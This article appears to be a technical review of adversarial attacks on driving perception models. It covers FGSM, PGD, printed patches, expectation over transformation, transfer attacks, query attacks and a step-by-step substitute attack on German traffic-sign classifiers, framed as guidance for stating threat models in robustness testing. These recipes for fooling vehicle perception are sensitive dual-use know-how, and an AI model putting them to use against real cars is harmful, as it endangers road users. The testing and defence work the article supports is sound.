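# Threat models and image datasets for testing adversarial attacks on driving perception

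## Adversarial images and the perception tasks they attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. In driving, the input is usually a camera image. For example, people can still recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but a car's software may report a speed limit sign or no sign at all. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in 2013. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) dates the first attacks on traffic-sign models to 2017.

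Most of this research uses public image datasets rather than road tests. A researcher alters labelled photographs of signs or street scenes, runs an already trained model on them and counts the errors. Corrupting the training data is a different kind of attack.

### From the camera to the driving decision

*SoK* (2022), a systematic review of security research on driving software, divides that software into four parts. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, localization works out where the vehicle is, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning picks a path and a speed. Camera images enter at perception, where several models may process the same frame.

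An object detector draws a box around each object in a frame, such as a stop sign, a pedestrian or a lane marking, and names its class. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a score for every class. It discards candidates with low confidence, then removes duplicates among boxes that overlap heavily, a step known as non-maximum suppression. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The final confidence is the objectness score times the class score. A pedestrian with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72 and passes a threshold of 0.5. If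 an attack lowers the objectness to 0.5, the confidence falls to 0.40 and the pedestrian drops out of the output.

In sign recognition, a detector first finds the sign in the scene, and a classifier then identifies it from the cropped image. Pavlitska and colleagues give two reasons why so much attack research targets signs. Only the camera can read them, so a laser scanner (lidar) cannot correct an error. Anyone can also print an altered sign and put it up.

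Other models work on the whole image. Segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or pavement to every pixel, and lane models find the lane markings. Monocular depth estimation computes a distance for every pixel from a single image. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on all of these, including road patches that look like dirt and mislead lane models, and patches on objects that corrupt the depth estimate.

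Tracking then links detections across frames to estimate each object's motion. Trackers usually keep an object for a few frames after the detector loses it, so a single missed detection may have no effect. The planner acts on the combined result.

This chain limits what a dataset test can prove. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, observed that most attacks target a single component and that the effect on later stages remained unstudied, apart from early work on detection and tracking that covered only a few video clips. *SoK* ranks the lack of system-level evaluation among the most critical gaps in the field. An error rate measured on a dataset is a model-level result, because it describes the output of one perception model. To get a system-level result, testers must separately measure what the vehicle displays or does.

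### An attack as an optimisation problem

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, θ, to lower a loss, L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

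$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use. This form is untargeted, since any wrong output will do. A targeted attack instead maximises the probability of one chosen wrong label.

The set of allowed changes, S, has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could swap the picture for another one. The usual limit lets each pixel value change by at most ε. An 8-bit image stores every colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides these values by 255, so the common budget ε = 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above half the range lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

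*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why a 3% change to each input value can be enough to alter a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour crop of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 3%), the sum shifts by about 0.96. A 64 × 64 crop with the same average weight shifts by four times as much, although no single pixel changes more than before. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

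Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from this:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full distance ε in that direction, however steep the gradient is. With ε = 8, a value of 120 with a positive gradient becomes 128. A value of 3 with a negative gradient would become −5, but pixel values can't be negative, so the attack clips it to 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this clipping as part of the method. On the simplest model that Goodfellow and colleagues tried, a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, one FGSM step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The ε in that test was a quarter of the pixel range, which is large, though people can still read the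 digits.

For a deep network a single step can overshoot or head the wrong way, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Suppose the pixel from the earlier example starts at 120, with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 128 in four steps and the projection holds it there. If the gradient turns negative after two steps, the value goes 122, 124, 122, 120, 118, 116, 114. FGSM would have raised that pixel to 128, when it should have been lowered. In practice, PGD also starts from a random point within the budget.

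Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps strengthen an attack. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a network they had trained to resist attacks at ε = 8. The network classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were unaltered, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. With the same model, images and ε, accuracy was about ten points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest. Testing a driving model against FGSM alone can therefore overstate its robustness.

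To check whether PGD misses much better attacks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points for a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but concede that isolated worse cases may exist.

### Patches, printing and the camera

An attack that edits every pixel needs access to the image file. On a street nobody can repaint the sky by 3%. The adversarial patch trades one limit for another: the attacker may change the pixels as strongly as they like, but only inside a small area. Cao and colleagues write the altered image as

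$$x_{adv} = x \odot (1-M) + \xi \odot M$$

where ξ is the patch and M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so that the original photograph survives everywhere outside it. Houben and colleagues describe the recipe. The attacker marks a region in each training image, places a randomly transformed copy of the patch there and repeatedly changes the patch's pixels to increase the model's error, often with PGD steps. The optimisation is the same as before with a different S. A printed sticker cannot change from frame to frame, though, so a patch meant for the street has to be universal, a single pattern that works across many images.

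Classifiers are easier to attack than detectors, according to Houben and colleagues, because a patch can imitate an object of another class and shift the prediction away from the true class. A detector evaluates thousands of candidate boxes, so a patch that hides an object must suppress every box that would otherwise detect it.

A physical attack changes the scene, the light or the camera before the camera takes the picture. If software pastes a patch into dataset photographs, the attack is digital, even if the patch looks like a sticker. Yan and Yin divide the work into three stages: computing the perturbation digitally, turning it into an object, and testing that object with a real sensor. The perturbation loses fidelity at each conversion. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so many attacks add a penalty, the non-printability score, for colours far from any printable one. The camera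 then adds noise, and the print's appearance in the image varies with angle, distance and light.

Small changes of this kind often undo an attack computed for one fixed image. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, builds the changes into the optimisation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \varepsilon$$

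T is a chosen distribution of transformations such as rotation, rescaling, brightness changes and noise, and t is one random draw from it. The attacker maximises the average log-probability of the target label yₜ over the transformed images while keeping the average visible difference d under a limit. The exact average can't be computed, so the algorithm draws a fresh sample of transformations at every step and follows the mean gradient over that sample.

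Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, applying 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the transformed views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in 2. For a printed baseball, it gave the attacker's label in 59 photographs and the correct label in 10. These results show that the attack can still work after printing and photography, but two objects are too few to estimate how often it will.

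In a control test, the classifier recognised only 70% of the unaltered photographs under the same random transformations. A tester who doesn't exclude the other 30% could count them as successes for an untargeted attack, even though the classifier fails on them without any attack.

A wider range of transformations in EOT generally requires a larger perturbation, and EOT accounts only for the conditions the attacker simulates. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Kevin Eykholt's group, which attacked stop signs with black and white stickers, found synthetic transformations too narrow and added photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels to the optimisation.

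An attacker can target sign detection without touching the sign. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) put a transparent film with faint coloured ovals on the camera lens to try to hide every stop sign while leaving other objects detectable. For the digital test, they blended the ovals into the images in software. For the physical test, they printed the film, stuck it on a lens and used a camera and a screen in a laboratory.

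### Three basic scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. It is the baseline for measuring an attack's effect, because an attack can cause few new errors in a model that already often misclassifies ordinary images.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Papers differ on which cases are eligible and what counts as success. If a classifier names 950 of 1,000 signs correctly and an untargeted attack changes 760 of those 950 answers, the clean accuracy is 95% and the ASR is 80%.

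A detector's score should also penalise false alarms. Mean average precision (mAP) averages precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) over levels of recall (the share of real objects found), and then over object classes. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5.

Published papers sometimes conflate a fall in mAP with a success rate, though the two are different quantities. Zolfi and colleagues state in their abstract that the lens film prevented the detection of 42.27% of stop signs. Their introduction gives the same 42.27% as the drop in the detector's average precision for stop signs, compared with 42.47% for the digital version. Average precision also depends on false alarms and on how the detector ranks its boxes, so the two quantities would be equal only by chance. On either reading, the digital and physical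 figures are close, which shows that the software blending imitated the real film well, at least in front of a screen.

### One experiment, three datasets

In an attack experiment, a dataset can be used to train the victim (the model under attack), to compute the attacker's perturbation, or to count the attack's successes. The phrase "tested on dataset X" often leaves unclear which use is meant.

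A victim model's training data determines which objects it can recognise. Pavlitska and colleagues note that a detector trained on MS-COCO, a general photo collection with 80 object categories, can recognise only one type of traffic sign, the stop sign. Much of the early work on detectors attacked stop signs for that reason, and its results provide little evidence about attacks on speed-limit signs.

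Only some attacks need separate images for computing the perturbation and testing it. FGSM and PGD, in their basic form, compute a new perturbation for each test image, so they use the same images for both. A universal patch needs separate test images, because its score on the images used to compute it may reflect a fit to those particular scenes.

In the lens-film experiment, Zolfi and colleagues used detectors already trained on MS-COCO. They optimised the film's pattern on stop-sign images from two street-level collections, about 500 from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) and about 750 from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), with a tenth held back for validation. They tested on about 500 images from LISA, a set of American driving videos split into frames. Keeping LISA out of the optimisation was a sound choice because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, and a random split would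 have put near-copies in both the optimisation and test sets.

LISA and MTSD mark only traffic signs, so the experimenters used their own detector, YOLOv5, to label cars, people and other objects, which makes those labels weaker. The film left "nearly 80%" of these other objects detectable, but on LISA that figure measures agreement with the detector's earlier output, including its mistakes.

A paper about driving may also train or evaluate its attack without driving images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains its patches on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and evaluates them on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, which are general photo collections. Such results may not carry over to the road. Cao and colleagues report that patches computed on images about 600 pixels across perform poorly on driving images of 1,200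 pixels or more, where pedestrians fill a smaller part of the frame and the patch has less influence on the detector.

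## Stating what the attacker knows

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the victim model. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, measured this on three neural networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image. They counted an attack as successful if it shifted the angle by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. With full access to the victim model, four of their five attacks succeeded on 98% of images on average. When they computed the perturbation on one network and used it against another, the average was 4%.

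Most papers label the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Authors disagree about what the last two mean, so readers can't tell from "black-box" alone what the attacker knew.

### Three labels, several meanings

In the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it by sending it inputs and reading its answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights (the parameters learned in training), or have data from the same distribution as the training data.

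Surveys largely agree on which attacks to call white-box, but they label transfer and query attacks differently. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, while a query attack builds it from the victim model's answers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls query attacks grey-box, because every answer reveals something about the victim, and transfer attacks black-box, because the attacker learns nothing directly from the victim. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "grey-box" for transfer attacks and "black-box" for attacks in which the attacker queries the victim and builds a substitute model from the answers.

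*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines both black-box and grey-box attacks as involving queries to the victim model, but a grey-box attacker also knows the model's architecture. Deng and colleagues also define black-box attacks by queries, although their own black-box experiment doesn't query the victim model.

The table applies these definitions to two attacks on the same sign classifier. In the transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate on public sign photographs, uses it to compute an altered image and never queries the victim. In the query attack, the attacker has no surrogate, doesn't know the victim's architecture and adjusts the image according to the victim's scores.

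| Source | Transfer attack without queries | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Wei and colleagues | Fits neither definition | Black-box |
| Deng and colleagues (2020) | Black-box in their experiment, but outside their definition | Black-box |
| NIST | Black-box, or grey-box if the attacker's data match the training data | Black-box |

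Even a single scheme can put the same attack in two categories. Zhang and colleagues count knowledge of the victim's dataset as partial knowledge, which makes an attacker grey-box, but they class transfer attacks as black-box. A transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on that dataset therefore fits both categories.

Some authors use "black-box" even for attacks that involve no model. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply the term to physical attacks on sensors, because shining a strong light into a camera requires knowledge of the hardware but not of the software behind it.

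The labels fail because they rank attackers on a single scale of knowledge, while real attackers differ in several ways at once. For example, an attacker with the victim's whole training set and no queries doesn't clearly know more or less than one with 10,000 queries and no data.

### Seven items to declare

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion after sorting 164 attacks on image classifiers. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", and this is not the *SoK* on driving software.) They replaced the single label with separate scales for query access, the form of the target model's output, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data, and they also record whether the attacker has a pretrained surrogate model. Their scheme covers only black-box attacks. For driving perception in general, a tester can state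 whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training data, preprocessing and any defence, what form of output the attacker sees, and how many queries the attacker can make.

Knowing the victim's architecture helps an attacker choose a good surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) tested nine surrogate designs against one classifier of handwritten digits. The victim misclassified 75.74% of the images produced with the surrogate that shared its architecture. For the other eight, the rate ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%, and the three lowest had no convolutional layers, the standard building blocks of image models. The paper describes the effect of architecture as limited, which is fair only if the attacker picks a convolutional network. An attacker who also knows the weights doesn't need a surrogate, because they can compute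 the victim's exact gradients.

Suya and colleagues classify the overlap between the attacker's data and the victim's training data as complete, partial or none. They compare distributions rather than files, so new photographs from the same source still count as complete overlap.

Preprocessing is everything done to an image before it reaches the model, such as cropping, resizing and rescaling pixel values. An attacker who knows these steps can include them when optimising the attack. Testers often give the attacker this knowledge without noticing, by using the same script to supply images of the same size to both the surrogate and victim models.

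Deng and colleagues tested a defence placed in front of the model. It reduces an image's colour depth, smooths it and raises an alarm if the steering angle then changes too much. At the best threshold, it detected 78% of attacks, with false alarms on 5% of normal images. None of the attacks was an "adaptive attack", NIST's term for one that takes the defence into account. Deng and colleagues mention a known method for evading the defence but left it out because they considered it too slow for use in a moving car. The 78% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't have time to evade it.

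The victim model may return scores for every class, scores for only the few most likely classes, only a label, or nothing. The number of queries needs a unit, such as queries per image, because some attacks query the model for each image and others make all their queries in advance.

### A transfer attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to misread a 30 km/h sign but has no access to the classifier. The attacker collects sign photographs and trains a surrogate model, or downloads a trained one. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can run PGD on it as in a white-box attack. They then present the resulting image to the target classifier once, with no chance to correct it.

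FGSM would compute the same perturbation for the surrogate and the victim if their gradients had the same sign at every pixel value, which helps explain why an attack computed on the surrogate can work on the victim. Papernot and colleagues compared these signs for pairs of digit classifiers and found that they agreed more often than they would by chance, mainly in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Zhang and colleagues list broader explanations from the literature, including that models with the same task learn similar features and draw similar boundaries between classes.

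Surrogate and victim models agree only partially, so success on the surrogate is a poor guide to success on the victim. Suya and colleagues found that attacks reached 100% success on the surrogate almost immediately, while the rate on the victim was still low. In their tests of targeted attacks, one method's success rate on the victim rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran well beyond the 40 steps they treated as conventional. A published test may therefore show a low transfer rate only because the attack was too short. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, and comparing methods at equal computing time rather than an equal number of steps.

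Attackers can also improve transfer by optimising one perturbation against several surrogates together, or by transforming the image randomly at every step, much as EOT does for physical attacks. Both methods make the perturbation less specific to one surrogate.

### Query attacks with scores and with labels

A score-based attack can do without a surrogate. The attacker changes the image slightly, watches how the victim's scores move and works out which changes help. The most direct version estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time:

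$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here h is a small step, eᵢ restricts the step to the i-th pixel value, and the attacker calculates the loss L from the returned scores. Each value requires two queries, so one gradient for the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour crop takes 6,144 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

Later methods use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction and averaging over several trials. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Woitschek's group used one such method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, against a publicly available traffic-sign classifier. The group simulated 1,000 transformations of the image but did no real-world tests.

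Random search tests random changes to the image instead of estimating gradients. The Square Attack, a widely used example, recolours a randomly placed square within the budget ε and queries the victim. The attacker keeps the square if the score for "30 km/h" falls, say from 0.92 to 0.88, and discards it if the score rises, then tries another square. According to Suya and colleagues, the best attacks with access to full scores often find an untargeted adversarial example in fewer than 100 queries.

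An attacker who sees only the label can't measure progress until the label changes. Label-only attacks, which NIST calls decision-based, therefore usually start from an image that already gets the wrong label. To make a 30 km/h sign read as 80, the attacker blends a photograph of it with one of an 80 km/h sign. The victim model's label shows whether each blend is on the "80" side of the boundary. The attacker can halve the interval with each query, which locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two photographs in ten queries.

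At that point the picture is still an obvious mixture of two signs. The attacker makes small moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original 30 km/h photograph without losing the label "80". The attack succeeds if the remaining difference fits within the budget before the attacker runs out of queries.

For targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report 20% success for the best label-only method and nearly 100% for methods that use full scores. But extra information helps only if the attacker has a method that uses it well. When the same researchers adapted the Square Attack to victim models that return only the top score, it mostly did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the score.

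Surrogate models can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four surrogates and access to the victim model's full scores. The attacker first tried a transfer attack on each image and used the Square Attack only where the transfer failed. The average fell from 2,317 queries per image to 117, with 100% success in both cases. A query count is therefore hard to judge unless the paper also lists the attacker's surrogates.

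### A worked case on German traffic signs

Pavlitska and colleagues credit Papernot's group with the first black-box attack on a classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of cropped sign photographs in 43 classes. The attacker queries the victim model for labels, uses them to train a surrogate, which Papernot's group calls a substitute, and then computes adversarial examples on the surrogate that transfer to the victim.

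Papernot and colleagues trained the victim themselves, on 35,000 GTSRB images of 32 × 32 pixels. The attacker saw only the label that the victim gave to each image. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The attacker took a small set of seed images, either the first 500 or the first 1,000 from the GTSRB test set.
2. The attacker asked the victim to label them.
3. The attacker trained a substitute on the images and the victim's labels.
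4. The attacker made one new image from each existing one, added the new images to the set and returned to step 2.
5. After six rounds, the attacker ran FGSM on the substitute and gave the altered images to the victim.

Step 4 makes the attack affordable. Random noise images didn't work as queries, because the substitute learned nothing useful from the labels. The paper instead generates new images with the rule

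$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

where S_ρ is the image set in round ρ, Õ(x) is the victim's label for image x, and J_F[Õ(x)] is the gradient of the substitute's score for that label. The rule moves each image a step λ = 0.1 in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly. Labels for such images show the attacker where the substitute's class boundaries differ from the victim's.

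Every round doubles the set, so n seed images require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. The paper doesn't state the total for traffic signs. By its formula, six rounds require 32,000 queries with 500 seeds and 64,000 with 1,000.

The substitutes were poor sign classifiers, with accuracies of 60.12% from 500 seeds and 71.42% from 1,000. Even so, at ε = 0.3, more than 98.98% of the altered images fooled the substitute, and between 64.24% and 69.03% fooled the victim. The substitute with 500 seeds did at least as well as the other two, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the victim.

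The success rate counts every altered image that the victim misclassified, but the paper doesn't give the victim's clean accuracy, so some of those images may have been misclassified even before the attack. The size of the perturbation is also unclear. The authors rescaled the sign images by their standard deviation and don't say whether ε refers to the rescaled values or to the original pixel range. On a pixel range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 would be almost ten times the common budget of 8/255. They describe the change as hard for people to notice, but readers can't compare its size with other results without knowing the scale.

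The 32,000 queries are a total for the whole attack. Once the substitute exists, the attacker can alter any number of images without querying the victim again. Averaged over the 10,000 test images, that is about three queries per image, far fewer than the 2,317 that the Square Attack needed in the comparison above. An attacker who wants to alter a single sign would need fewer queries with the Square Attack.

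Papernot and colleagues also slowed the doubling by extending only a random sample of the images after the first few rounds. In their example with handwritten digits, ten rounds from 100 seeds took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Against a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, this change and a variation in the step direction reduced the queries from 6,400 to 2,000, while the misclassification rate fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%. Amazon's service returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues used only the labels. NIST's taxonomy nevertheless describes the substitute attack as score-based.

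The seven items show how much this attack differs from the transfer test by Deng and colleagues, although both papers use the label "black-box".

| Item | Papernot and colleagues, traffic signs | Deng and colleagues (2020), steering |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Unknown; the attacker chooses another convolutional network | Unknown; the attacker uses a different network |
| Weights | Unknown | Unknown |
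| Training data | Not available, but the seed images come from the same collection | The victim's own training set |
| Preprocessing | Same input size for substitute and victim | Same input size for all networks |
| Defence | None | None |
| Form of answer | Label only | None |
| Number of queries | 32,000 or 64,000 in total, by the paper's formula | 0 |

### Shared training data as hidden knowledge

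In both experiments the attacker's images come from the same collection as the victim's training data. This is common in research because it is convenient. A group downloads one dataset, trains several models on it, and treats one as the victim and another as the surrogate. The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the victim, but the surrogate was trained on data with the same cameras, cropping and list of classes.

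Suya and colleagues found that most research on transfer attacks assumes the attacker's data completely overlaps with the target model's training data. Commercial models with secret training data come closest to the case of no overlap, and earlier work they cite shows that success rates drop considerably without overlap. They think the most realistic attacker has plenty of data roughly similar to the training data, for example from the internet, but none of the 164 attacks they surveyed covered that case.

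Papernot and colleagues checked for this effect with handwritten digits. In one version of the attack, the seeds were 150 images from the test set of MNIST, the dataset on which the victim was trained. In the other, the seeds were 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The victim misclassified 84.24% of the altered images in the first version and 78.72% in the second. Some of the difference may come from the smaller number of seeds, so the shared source seems to have mattered only moderately. In both versions, though, the attacker could also learn from thousands of the victim's labels. An attacker without queries has no such labels to make up for unsuitable data. Papernot and colleagues did not run a comparable check for traffic signs.

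Shared training data doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer either. The three steering networks in Deng and colleagues' study were all trained on the same 33,805 road images, released by the online school Udacity, yet the average transfer rate was only 4%. One attack reached 30.0% when computed on the largest network and used against the smallest, but only 2.6% in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues suggest that steering models, which output a number instead of a class, may have less in common than classifiers do. They tried only three attacks, each with a single surrogate, so a stronger transfer attack might do better.

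A downloaded surrogate can give the attacker the same hidden knowledge. Suya and colleagues classify a pretrained model by its training data, even if the attacker never sees those data. By this rule, two detectors trained on MS-COCO have complete overlap in training data, however different their architectures.

A tester can measure the advantage of sharing training data with the victim by running the attack twice, once with a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset and once with a surrogate trained on a different one, while keeping the victim, test images and perturbation budget the same. The two datasets will rarely have identical classes, so the tester has to match the labels and leave out signs that appear in only one dataset. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the shared data contributed. The result with separate data is closer to what an outsider could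 achieve, so it is the better one to report if the paper gives only one figure.

### What an outsider could know about a commercial system

Manufacturers that keep their perception software closed don't publish its architecture, weights or training data, and their cars don't show drivers confidence scores. An ordinary user will probably see at most a label, such as a speed limit on the dashboard. Of the attacks described so far, an attacker with only this access could use transfer without queries or, with much more effort, label-only queries.

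Anyone with a computer and a public dataset can attempt a transfer attack without queries. The attacker needs no contact with the car before putting up the finished sign. But the attacker can't check beforehand whether the sign will work, and only tests on production cars can show how often these attacks work on them.

Someone who owns or rents the car can, in principle, make label-only queries. Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker can send unlimited queries to a model on hardware they possess, even if encryption protects the weights. Time is a more practical limit. If it took ten seconds to show the camera one sign and read the dashboard, 32,000 queries would take about 89 hours. The substitute attack also assumes that the victim model receives the exact pixel values the attacker chose, but a screen and a camera alter all of them. The dashboard shows the whole system's output,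 after tracking and perhaps a comparison with map data, so it may not match the classifier's label for a single image. A query count from a dataset test therefore underestimates the effort needed on a real car.

Score-based and white-box attacks require inside access to the system, which an attacker might gain by extracting the software from the car, through a leak or as an employee. Deng and colleagues (2020) assume an intruder who plants malicious software through an over-the-air update and alters the camera images before the model receives them. This intruder can do far more than someone with a printed sticker, so a success rate obtained under this assumption is weak evidence of how well a sticker would work.

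Real attackers may not use optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Phishing websites are very different from traffic signs, but the study suggests that tests should also include simple manipulations that require no knowledge of the model, such as covering part of a sign, alongside optimised ones.

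### The case for testing white-box anyway

The main argument for white-box testing, which NIST gives, is that it shows how a system holds up against the worst case, even if outsiders rarely have white-box access. A failed transfer attack shows only that one surrogate and one method didn't work, and the next attacker may have a better surrogate or run the optimisation for longer. If a strong white-box attack fails, attackers with less knowledge have little reason to expect success within the same perturbation budget.

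Deng and colleagues conclude from the gap between 98% and 4% that developers should keep their models confidential. This is sensible, but they add that other researchers have extracted information from deployed models. A manufacturer that relies on the 4% figure therefore needs to know what happens if its model leaks, and it can easily run the white-box test because it already has the weights.

A high white-box success rate shows only that the model has a weakness within the stated budget, though authors sometimes claim more. Determining whether an outsider could find and use that weakness requires a transfer or query test with realistic data.

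A white-box test with a weak attack understates the worst case, as FGSM did compared with PGD, and a transfer attack can reveal this. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM fooled it on 10.12% of images using the classifier's own gradients and on 38.54% using those of a substitute model, although the attacker with the substitute knew much less. The training had made the classifier's gradients unreliable for finding its weaknesses, an effect known as gradient masking, but the substitute's gradients could still be used to find them.

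A transfer attack is worth running even when only the white-box result matters. If the transfer attack succeeds more often at the same ε, the white-box attack is too weak to represent the worst case. The tester needs to strengthen it, for example by replacing FGSM with PGD, adding random restarts or including the defence in the optimisation.

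## Stating what the attacker wants and can change

A success rate means little unless the tester states the attacker's goal. If a sticker makes a detector report a stop sign as a yield sign, the attack has succeeded if the goal was any wrong label, but failed if the goal was to make the detector miss the sign. The tester also has to state where the attacker can intervene and how large a change they can make. Chi, Msahli and colleagues similarly describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*.

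### Goals

A sign classifier gives every image a label, so an attacker can only change which label it gives. GTSRB has 43 classes, so an untargeted attack on one of its signs succeeds if the classifier gives any of the 42 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the one the attacker chose. An untargeted success rate would count all 42 errors equally, although some are more dangerous than others. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 slows down, but one that reads it as 80 may speed up. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read 30 as 80.

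A detector can fail in more ways. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. Gupta and Passerone describe electronic displays that show false pedestrians or speed limits, which can make a car brake hard or drive too fast. If the detector finds a real object but gives it the wrong class, some researchers call this an "altering attack". *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for attacks on sign classifiers. An appearing attack needs its own score, because the false negative rate counts only real objects that the detector misses or misclassifies.

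For a depth model, the attacker may want an object to seem closer or farther away. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on nuScenes, a driving dataset that combines camera images with lidar measurements. The attack, a scratch on the lens, made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or up to 36% farther away. At those extremes, a car that the model would otherwise place at 50 metres would appear at 34 or 68 metres. Underestimating the distance could cause needless braking, and overestimating it could cause late braking, so a tester should report the two directions separately. Averaging them would let an error of 10 metres in one direction cancel an equal error in the other.

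Other attacks try to change the car's path. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks end-to-end planners, which compute a path directly from camera images. It uses separate loss terms to make the planner drift off the road or into the wrong lane, ignore surrounding traffic, or brake abruptly. Recorded images can show that a planner made one wrong decision, but not where the car would have ended up, because the next image comes from the path the car really took. Testing the whole manoeuvre requires a simulator or a real car.

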